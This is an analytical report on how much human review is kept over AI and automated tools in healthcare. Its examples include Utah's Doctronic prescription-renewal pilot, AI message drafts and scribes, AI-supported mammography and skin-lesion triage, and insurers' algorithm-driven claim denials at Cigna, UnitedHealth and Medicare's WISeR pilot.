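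Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with its approvals, denials, agreement rates and complaints, along with any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". If the metformin patient went to hospital with a complication, Doctronic might not find out, because the staff there would have no particular reason to tell it. The company also promised that a language model would review every interaction. In phase three this would be the only routine check on most renewals, and it would also miss complications that nobody reported to Doctronic.

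To support its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both company founders were among the researchers. An urgent-care visit also raises different questions from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes the evidence from before the launch as limited.

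### Which 250 cases, and what follows them

The state changed its rule for when Doctronic can stop waiting for a physician, so published accounts disagree. The signed agreement puts this after the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, if the office approves.

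The new rule makes the test larger. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance if the groups follow those classes. Drugs that few patients request will also stay under full review for longer. But a class can include drugs with very different risks. The list puts aspirin in the same class as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, so many uneventful aspirin renewals could help release two drugs that need much closer monitoring from full review.

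Accounts of the later phases conflict too. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company samples 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, physicians must review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the same order as the agreement. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention phase two sampling, so the agreement is the more reliable source.

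ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, said in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Under the agreement, the software would then send renewals on its own, but a physician would still read each one afterwards until phase three.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from phase one only. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it.

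Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The first reviewer agreed with about 66 of those and had doubts about six or seven. The second reviewer would have renewed about four of the doubtful ones, leaving about two that neither physician was ready to renew.

The 97% figure can only be higher than the 91%, because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts. Nobody reported a second opinion on the cases where the first reviewer had agreed, so the results don't show how many of those a more careful colleague would have stopped. A second review of a random sample of these cases might have turned some approvals into disagreements.

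TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example of what the first reviewers asked for. The metformin case lacked these results. A reviewer who asked for a kidney test would have been right, but if a colleague then approved the renewal without one, the case would still count toward the 97%. Physicians in both roles based their judgment on the information the software had gathered.

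The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the main safety figures so far come from the company being tested. This doesn't mean the physicians were dishonest, and they did question about one in eleven recommended renewals, but they know their employer wants the pilot to advance. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the state for having no plan for an independent evaluation. The office has since started one, but neither its slides for the medical board nor its FAQ reports any findings.

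The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides also claim that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The comparison would be useful if two physicians had independently judged the same cases without seeing the software's recommendation, but the slides don't describe how the state made the comparison.

Physicians called 31% of the escalations overly cautious, which is about nine of every 100 requests. The state said it welcomed caution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could save patients some waiting, but the software would then renew prescriptions it used to pass to a physician, and the 91% agreement figure would no longer apply. The state would need to measure agreement again, especially for the kinds of cases the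 software had stopped escalating.

### Rare harm and small samples

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tested the software by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

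Even if 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be fairly high, up to 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). If the software seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that 250 cases would include no such patient, and a 29% chance that even 1,250 would not. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without serious harm.

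Phase one also can't measure what would happen without a physician, because the physician stops renewals she considers unsafe. Errors she misses can still harm patients, but harm from a drug that slowly becomes unsuitable might take months to appear. Following patients' laboratory results and hospital admissions for a year would take longer than counting how often the physician agrees, but it would be much more informative.

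In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the software should have more information about patients. It compared three options: require access to the patient's health record or a free telehealth visit, encourage one of these and record why patients decline, or change nothing. The office recommended the second because a strict requirement would shut out some patients without a regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate it cites. It also argued that pharmacists, telehealth companies and clinicians covering for colleagues already renew prescriptions with little information.

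Access is a good reason to hesitate over a strict rule. The memorandum also argues that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, but this argument is weaker. The memorandum calls a kidney test relevant to metformin, which is on the list, yet it proposes extra checks only for other drugs. It also acknowledges that long-term records are most informative in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

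### The medical board's objection

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The letter carried the names of 11 of the board's 14 members. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on unsuitable treatment for years. They also complained that the board heard of the agreement only after the service was live. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that members were essentially told they had no say. The letter is dated 20 April, although the Associated Press dated it to March.

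The state refused the next day, replying that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and reminded the board that its role was advisory. It also suggested that writing a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the open-meetings law, and it invited the board to examine the pilot's agreement and escalation rates.

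The state's answer is reasonable for phase one if the reviewers catch most errors, but experiments with planted errors give some reason to doubt that they do. The answer also doesn't address the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to find out whether renewals can go ahead without a clinician's reassessment. The ACP stated the objection in a way the state could test, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewal without clear, independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness.

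In response to the dispute, the state and the board set up a working group that now discusses new proposals, and the state removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. The state also says outside clinical and technical evaluators will assess new applicants. In its slides, the state asks for the board's help with about 40 further proposals.

### More pilots and stricter terms

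Utah added three AI pilots in October 2026, covering first prescriptions for acne (Nolla Health), refills (August AI) and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (Expect Fitness) (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, notes that these systems could eventually provide treatment without human review. An earlier agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs.

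Nolla's software goes further than Doctronic's, because it diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment. The state has limited it to adults with milder acne and to low-risk creams and gels. It must block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne. The terms for these pilots are also more exact than Doctronic's:

| Company | Review before release | Condition for lighter review |
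|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | State approval, with no pass mark in the agreement |
| Legion Health | One physician, for 250 requests | More than 98% agreement, then more than 99% over 1,000 requests reviewed afterwards |
| Nolla Health | Two independent physicians for every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop over hundreds of cases |

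A hard stop is a fixed rule that makes the software hand a case to a person, for example when a patient mentions suicide. Under Legion's terms, as summarised by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic would have stayed in phase one because its agreement rate was below the required 98%. The rate was 91%, or 97% on a more generous count, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

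A pass mark of 98% over 250 cases, which allows four disagreements, is still a fairly rough test. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time by luck, though the following 1,000 cases would probably reveal the shortfall. A pass mark also gives the company a reason to employ reviewers who tend to agree with its software. Requiring two independent physicians, as the state does for Nolla, makes that harder, provided that neither sees the other's answer.

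For the care-pathway pilots, a critical failure or severe adverse event triggers a report within 24 hours and a return to full physician review. After that, sampling covers at least 10% of cases a month, and physicians review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. Doctronic's agreement doesn't automatically restore full physician review after such an event, though the state can end the agreement at any time.

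Every prescription in the pilots goes out under a licensed physician's name, even when she has approved only the protocol that the software follows. A physician in that role can hardly be the main safeguard for a patient she has never heard of. The state assures the public that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", but this is hard to reconcile with the licensing division's promise not to enforce some of those standards against Doctronic's named prescribers.

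### Message drafts in daily use

Most supervision in clinics is routine. For example, when a patient writes through the hospital's portal, software drafts a reply, and a clinician uses it, edits it or starts again. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) reports that clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York used about 19% of the drafts. When they started from a draft, they finished about 7% sooner than when they wrote from scratch.

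Together, those two figures suggest a small saving. If a clinic spends 7% less time on a fifth of its messages, it saves between 1% and 2% of its messaging time, and clinicians also have to read the drafts they reject. But low use isn't necessarily a failure. A clinician who discards four out of five drafts is making some judgment about them, and pushing for higher use might lead clinicians to read the drafts less carefully.

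Studies at the first hospitals to try such tools found much the same. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) reported that clinicians at Stanford used about 20% of drafts and saved no measurable time, though they felt less burdened. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) found that physicians at UC San Diego spent about 22% more time reading messages and sent replies that were about 18% longer, with no significant change in the time they spent replying. Those drafts came from models that are now several generations old. Drafts from newer models may be more usable, but clinicians would still need to read them.

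Clinicians who edit AI drafts may overestimate how much their editing changes the reply. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked cancer doctors to answer simulated patient questions by hand and then by editing AI drafts. The content of the edited replies was closer to the AI's drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote by hand. Some of the borrowed content was useful advice that a busy doctor would have left out. But a draft also influences which topics the doctor considers, so the doctor may not think of an urgent symptom that the draft omits. In the simulated inbox with planted errors, some physicians edited the wording of a dangerous reply but sent it with the dangerous error still in it.

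None of the hospital studies counted how many drafts containing errors clinicians sent. Counting them would have required comparing a sample of sent messages with the patients' charts.

### AI-written visit notes

Ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, have stronger evidence behind them, including randomised trials. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to one of two products or to writing notes as usual. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group. With Microsoft's DAX, the difference was under 2% and could have been due to chance. Physicians used the products in only about three visits in ten, which would have diluted any effect.

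The time on a note includes reading and correcting the draft, so the 9.5% saving already accounts for that work. It doesn't show whether physicians corrected the drafts thoroughly, since a physician who signs without reading saves the most time. The UCLA physicians reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 notes with their transcripts sentence by sentence, so the error count didn't depend on a busy physician noticing mistakes. They found that 1.47% of the notes' sentences contained something the transcript didn't support, and judged 44% of those errors to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the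 transcript's sentences that should have been included, and about 17% of the omissions were major.

Per-sentence error rates make the reviewer's problem look smaller than it is. With about 29 sentences in a note, a rate of 1.47% means roughly two unsupported statements in every five notes. A physician who sees 20 patients in a day would have to find about eight, of which three or four would be major. The notes also had nearly four omissions each. The 450 notes came from a series of experiments that gave the model different instructions, and the better instructions produced fewer errors, so these are not the error rates of a finished product in 2026.

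A physician usually has to rely on memory to find omissions in a note, which is easier at the end of the visit than at the end of the day. A clinic could reasonably ask physicians to sign each note before the next patient comes in, though this would use up some of the time the scribe saved.

Less checking has not been justified for either drafts or notes. Clinicians still approve each one, and the studies mostly measure whether approving them has become quicker or more pleasant. In medical screening, some users of AI systems have instead set out to show that fewer people could do the checking.

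### Mammograms in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, tested whether software could identify which mammograms need two readers. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

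Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the main screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the comparison group. They found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were slightly more common with AI support, affecting 1.5% of women compared with 1.4%.

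Some small cancers found at screening would never have troubled the patient, and finding them leads to treatment she didn't need. Finding more cancers therefore doesn't prove that screening has improved. A stronger test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. These include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible.

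The trial's interval-cancer results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026. Over two years there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't prove that AI support reduces them. The AI group required 44% fewer readings.

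Screening found 81% of cancers in the AI group and 74% in the comparison group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, which removed the second reader only for cases that the software rated lower-risk. The result therefore doesn't support letting software clear mammograms alone. The trial also tested one product in one country with experienced radiologists, some of whom might read differently after ten years of software directing their attention. Counting readings also doesn't account for hard mammograms taking longer to read than easy ones. Within those limits, a screening service that copied the arrangement would have good reason to reassign many of its second readers.

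### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, comes closer to working alone. Staff photograph a suspicious mole or patch of skin through a magnifying lens, and the software classifies it. In hospitals that use DERM autonomously, a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. At first, hospitals had a dermatologist review the cases it cleared, but some later dropped that step.

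Thomas and colleagues (2023) analysed DERM's use at NHS hospitals in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment*. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, DERM detected 95–100% of melanomas and 96–97.6% of all skin cancers, depending on the hospital and software version. The older version correctly recognised 41–49% of benign lesions and the newer one 70–73%. A change this large is a good reason to tie any permission for autonomous use to a particular version.

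At these percentages, the software still clears some patients who have cancer. If 80 of 1,000 referred lesions are cancerous and DERM detects 97% of them, it will miss two or three. Dermatologists miss some too, so DERM should be compared with the service patients would otherwise get, including the wait for it. Outcomes are harder to confirm for cleared patients. A surgeon sends a suspicious lesion to a laboratory, but nobody biopsies a mole that the software has classified as harmless, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient returns.

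In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. It judged that the software could substantially reduce the number of cases dermatologists have to see. It also wanted better evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin. The existing studies included few of these patients, so an average detection rate from those studies can't justify removing the dermatologist for everyone.

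### Earning lighter checking

The evidence for each system differs most in where the correct answer came from.

| System | Who checks now | Evidence for checking less |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic renewals | A physician approves each one in phase one | Agreement with the company's own physicians |
| Message drafts | A clinician reads each one before sending | Use and time, with no count of errors sent |
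| Visit notes | A clinician corrects and signs each one | Time saved, with error counts from separate tests |
| MASAI mammograms | One radiologist reads each, and two read the highest-risk ones | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up |
| DERM skin lesions | Dermatologists see the lesions it doesn't clear | Confirmed diagnoses, with less certainty about cleared patients |

The Swedish trial could detect errors that the radiologists and the software both made, because missed cancers are eventually diagnosed. Utah has no equivalent check yet, so when a physician and the software make the same error, it counts as agreement.

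Doctors renew prescriptions every day without a trial, and Utah patients who can't get an appointment run risks by going without their drugs. These are fair reasons to run the pilot, but phase three would remove a person from most cases, so the state needs to know how the pilot's patients fare compared with those whose doctors renew their drugs. It could learn this by offering the service first to a randomly chosen half of the patients who apply, and comparing both halves' missed doses, laboratory results and hospital admissions a year later. The state already plans to measure health outcomes in later phases, but measuring them before it withdraws the physician would let the results influence that decision.

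## Administrative staff: claims, coding and prior authorization

When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient may give up or pay the bill, and the error is never counted, whereas a cancer that breast screening misses is usually diagnosed later. Insurers used software to prepare refusals for doctors to sign long before current AI systems existed, so some of the best-documented failures of human review come from this work.

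### What the software does and what staff still do

For prior authorization, a clinic sends the insurer records to show that a patient needs a treatment, such as a spinal injection. In claims review, which usually happens after treatment, the insurer decides whether to pay the bill the clinic has sent. A coder assigns the codes on the bill from the clinician's note, and these codes largely determine the payment.

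| Process | Steps software can take | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization, at the clinic | Checks whether the insurer requires approval, collects records, submits the request and tracks it | Clerks find missing documents and chase replies; clinicians argue disputed cases |
| Prior authorization, at the insurer | Compares the request with the coverage criteria and approves clear matches | Nurse reviewers examine unclear requests; medical directors decide on denials |
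| Claims, at the clinic | Checks the claim against the insurer's rules and assembles documents for an appeal | Clerks handle exceptions and approve complex claims |
| Claims, at the insurer | Matches treatments to diagnoses, then pays or flags the claim | Medical directors sign denials made on medical grounds |
| Coding | Reads the note, proposes codes and may send simple charts straight to billing | Coders check proposed codes and code the difficult charts |

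The clinic's side of this list largely follows Foley & Lardner's *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, which the law firm wrote with the founders of XY.AI, a company that sells such agents. The article says well-designed agents will probably make fewer errors than manual processes, but gives no error rates. Other figures also reflect expectations more than results. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that AI could automate 50–75% of the manual work in prior authorization. It also cites a survey in which 92% of health insurers in 16 states used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, so the figure gives little indication of how many used AI to make decisions.

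Prior authorization can be a critical process, even though the staff who do it don't treat patients, because an error can delay treatment. If a clerk's software leaves out the scan that proves a fractured vertebra, the insurer may refuse the procedure, and the patient stays in pain while the clinic appeals. Foley & Lardner recommend prior authorization as a starting point for agents on the grounds that the consequences of an error are financial rather than clinical, but this is wrong for many requests. Coding can also be a critical process, because a false code can make a bill unlawful.

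### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it for medical reasons. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled these reviews. A program called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If the two didn't match, the claim went to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

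Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At two minutes each, they would have taken her about two years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled, so managers could see these volumes.

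Cigna had been paying claims for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at them. When it considered adding the test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing those 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the savings depended on doctors not doing the review that the law required of them.

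Appeals were a weak safeguard. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test. An outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test.

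Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. This fairly distinguishes PXDX from prior authorization, though a patient who has had to pay for one test may refuse the next. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said it only identified claims that Cigna already had a right to deny, and that cutting unneeded care lowers costs for everyone.

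PXDX was also a fixed list, far simpler than a language model, so anyone could have read it and found the entries that were too strict. A newer system that uses a patient's whole chart might make fewer crude mistakes, but a doctor would find its reasoning harder to check in a few seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. This defence has had some success. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge found that three plaintiffs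 had no standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients who receive a denial letter signed by a doctor can't easily tell whether software was involved.

Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the reporting, neither case has resolved whether a 1.2-second review is lawful.

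### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the dispute over nH Predict, the reviewers had more contact with their cases. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny patients coverage that their insurance agreements promised. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare benefits.

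Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, that managers had told staff to keep rehab stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. An employee with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have had about four extra days in total. Such a target can defeat oversight even when reviewers have enough time and know the patient well, because managers would count a justified exception against them.

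UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both accounts could be partly true if a doctor signed every denial but the prediction determined which cases reached the doctor and when.

The complaint alleges that patients or their doctors win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, and calls this the tool's error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, out of 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and about 180 reversed, while the other 99,800 would not be reviewed again. People probably appeal the worst decisions more often, so the error rate across all denials is likely lower than 90%. But an insurer can't treat the lack of an appeal as evidence that a denial was correct.

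Official figures show the same pattern beyond one company. A June letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) cites two reports by the health department's inspector general. The 2018 report found that appeals overturned 75% of Medicare Advantage denials, and the 2026 report found that they overturned 95% of denials for post-acute care. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The timing suggests automation may have contributed to the rise, but other policies also changed in those years.

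The court dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025. The remaining claims depend on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members. According to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's Payer Issues, the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the tool was inaccurate if they can prove that it replaced physicians in making those decisions.

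UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether this had happened to the named plaintiffs, but the judge refused in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) addressed the plaintiffs' request for more documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the result as broad access to the insurer's AI claims process.

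The case was still far from a verdict in August. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth argues that the Medicare Act overrides all the claims, that the plaintiffs should have completed the official appeals process first, and that they sued the wrong party. It also wants to add a defence based on insurance rates filed with regulators. The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it is too late to do so.

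### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool can help with the review, but it must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely only on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool.

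Requiring insurers to consider the individual patient is more useful than requiring a physician, since Cigna already had physicians. If a state only regulates who must sign, an insurer can comply by having a doctor sign 50 decisions in a batch. But a doctor who never opens the file will struggle to show that anyone considered the patient's history.

Other states have set different rules. Pierce explains in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that Texas Senate Bill 815 forbids insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The bill also lets the state insurance department audit insurers' systems. Nebraska prohibits only denials based solely on AI. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent judgment.

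The Texas wording looks strictest, but it's hard to apply. If software flags a request as doubtful and a doctor then agrees, one could argue that the software made part of the decision or that it only sorted requests for review. A regulator could learn more by comparing how often doctors deny flagged requests with how often they deny similar unflagged ones. A large difference would suggest that the flag influenced the decision.

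State laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules cover Medicare Advantage, and in 2024 CMS told those insurers that they could use an algorithm to assist with a coverage decision but had to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS encourages these companies to use AI. Doctors can skip the request, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

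Under the rule in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, software may approve a request, and CMS wants automatic approval wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Proper review is feasible at this scale. Records that CMS released after a lawsuit by EFF, a digital-rights group, show that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 3,300 hours, enough to occupy six or seven full-time clinicians. At the same pace, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have needed nearly 150 doctors. But the rule sets no minimum review time, and EFF's account of the records doesn't show how long WISeR's clinicians spent.

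CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care, which gives them a reason to deny it. CMS also audits their decisions, makes them process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, and withholds payment for denials that patients or doctors overturn on appeal. These measures discourage wrong denials, but EFF found that low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5–10%. If patients rarely appeal, a company will also keep its share for most of its wrong denials.

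The launch went badly. One contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes CMS's warning letters to four of the six contractors. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters. It had also denied more requests than it approved, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

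For patients, a late approval can do much the same harm as a denial, and a rule about who reviews denials doesn't help while a request is still undecided. A report from the office of Sen. Cantwell, who represents Washington and opposes the pilot, says urgent approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals went from taking one day to taking 15–20 days. Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients cried in pain while waiting for spinal procedures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints, along with officials' argument that prior authorization reduces fraud and controls costs.

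In the first study of the pilot's effects, published in *JAMA* in October, Hannah Neprash and colleagues used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, which makes other explanations less likely. The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, perhaps because the contractors fixed early faults or clinics learned what to submit.

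The researchers couldn't tell whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed. Some of the drop may also come from doctors deciding that a request wasn't worth the paperwork. No clinician reviews those cases, because the contractor never receives them. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes co-author Michael Barnett, who questioned whether the extra work would be justified if it changed relatively little about who gets care.

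Prior authorization can reduce spending without obvious harm. CMS's request for applications cites an evaluation of an earlier programme for scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospitalisations or deaths. A similar evaluation of WISeR would be much more informative than the number of denials, but the pilot may not last long enough for one. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, and the stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

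### Coders as auditors

Suppose coding software proposes a code for chronic kidney disease based on the metformin patient's new blood test. A coder can't assign a diagnosis from a laboratory value alone. A clinician has to have made the diagnosis, and chronic kidney disease normally means at least three months of abnormal results. A coder who starts from the note would find no such diagnosis, but one who audits the software's work sees the code beside a plausible test result and has to notice that no clinician has made the diagnosis.

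As with AI-written notes, omissions are harder to find than wrong additions. A coder can check a proposed code by looking for the sentence that supports it, but to find a missing code she has to read the whole chart, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save. Her hourly target should also fall if simple charts go straight to billing, because the charts left for her will be more complex.

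Good public evidence on current coding products is scarce. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush and colleagues, 2024) tested models by giving them the official descriptions of codes and asking for the matching code. GPT-4, the best of them, was exactly right for 34% of current American diagnosis codes and 50% of procedure codes. The models had to answer from memory, whereas a commercial product can look codes up, so these results are better evidence of the danger of using a bare chatbot than of how products on sale in 2026 perform.

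Human coders are not a perfect standard either. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns et al., 2012) found a median accuracy of 83% across studies of British hospitals. An AI product could plausibly do better, particularly on routine charts, but a hospital should test that on its own charts, with coders who haven't seen the product's answers.

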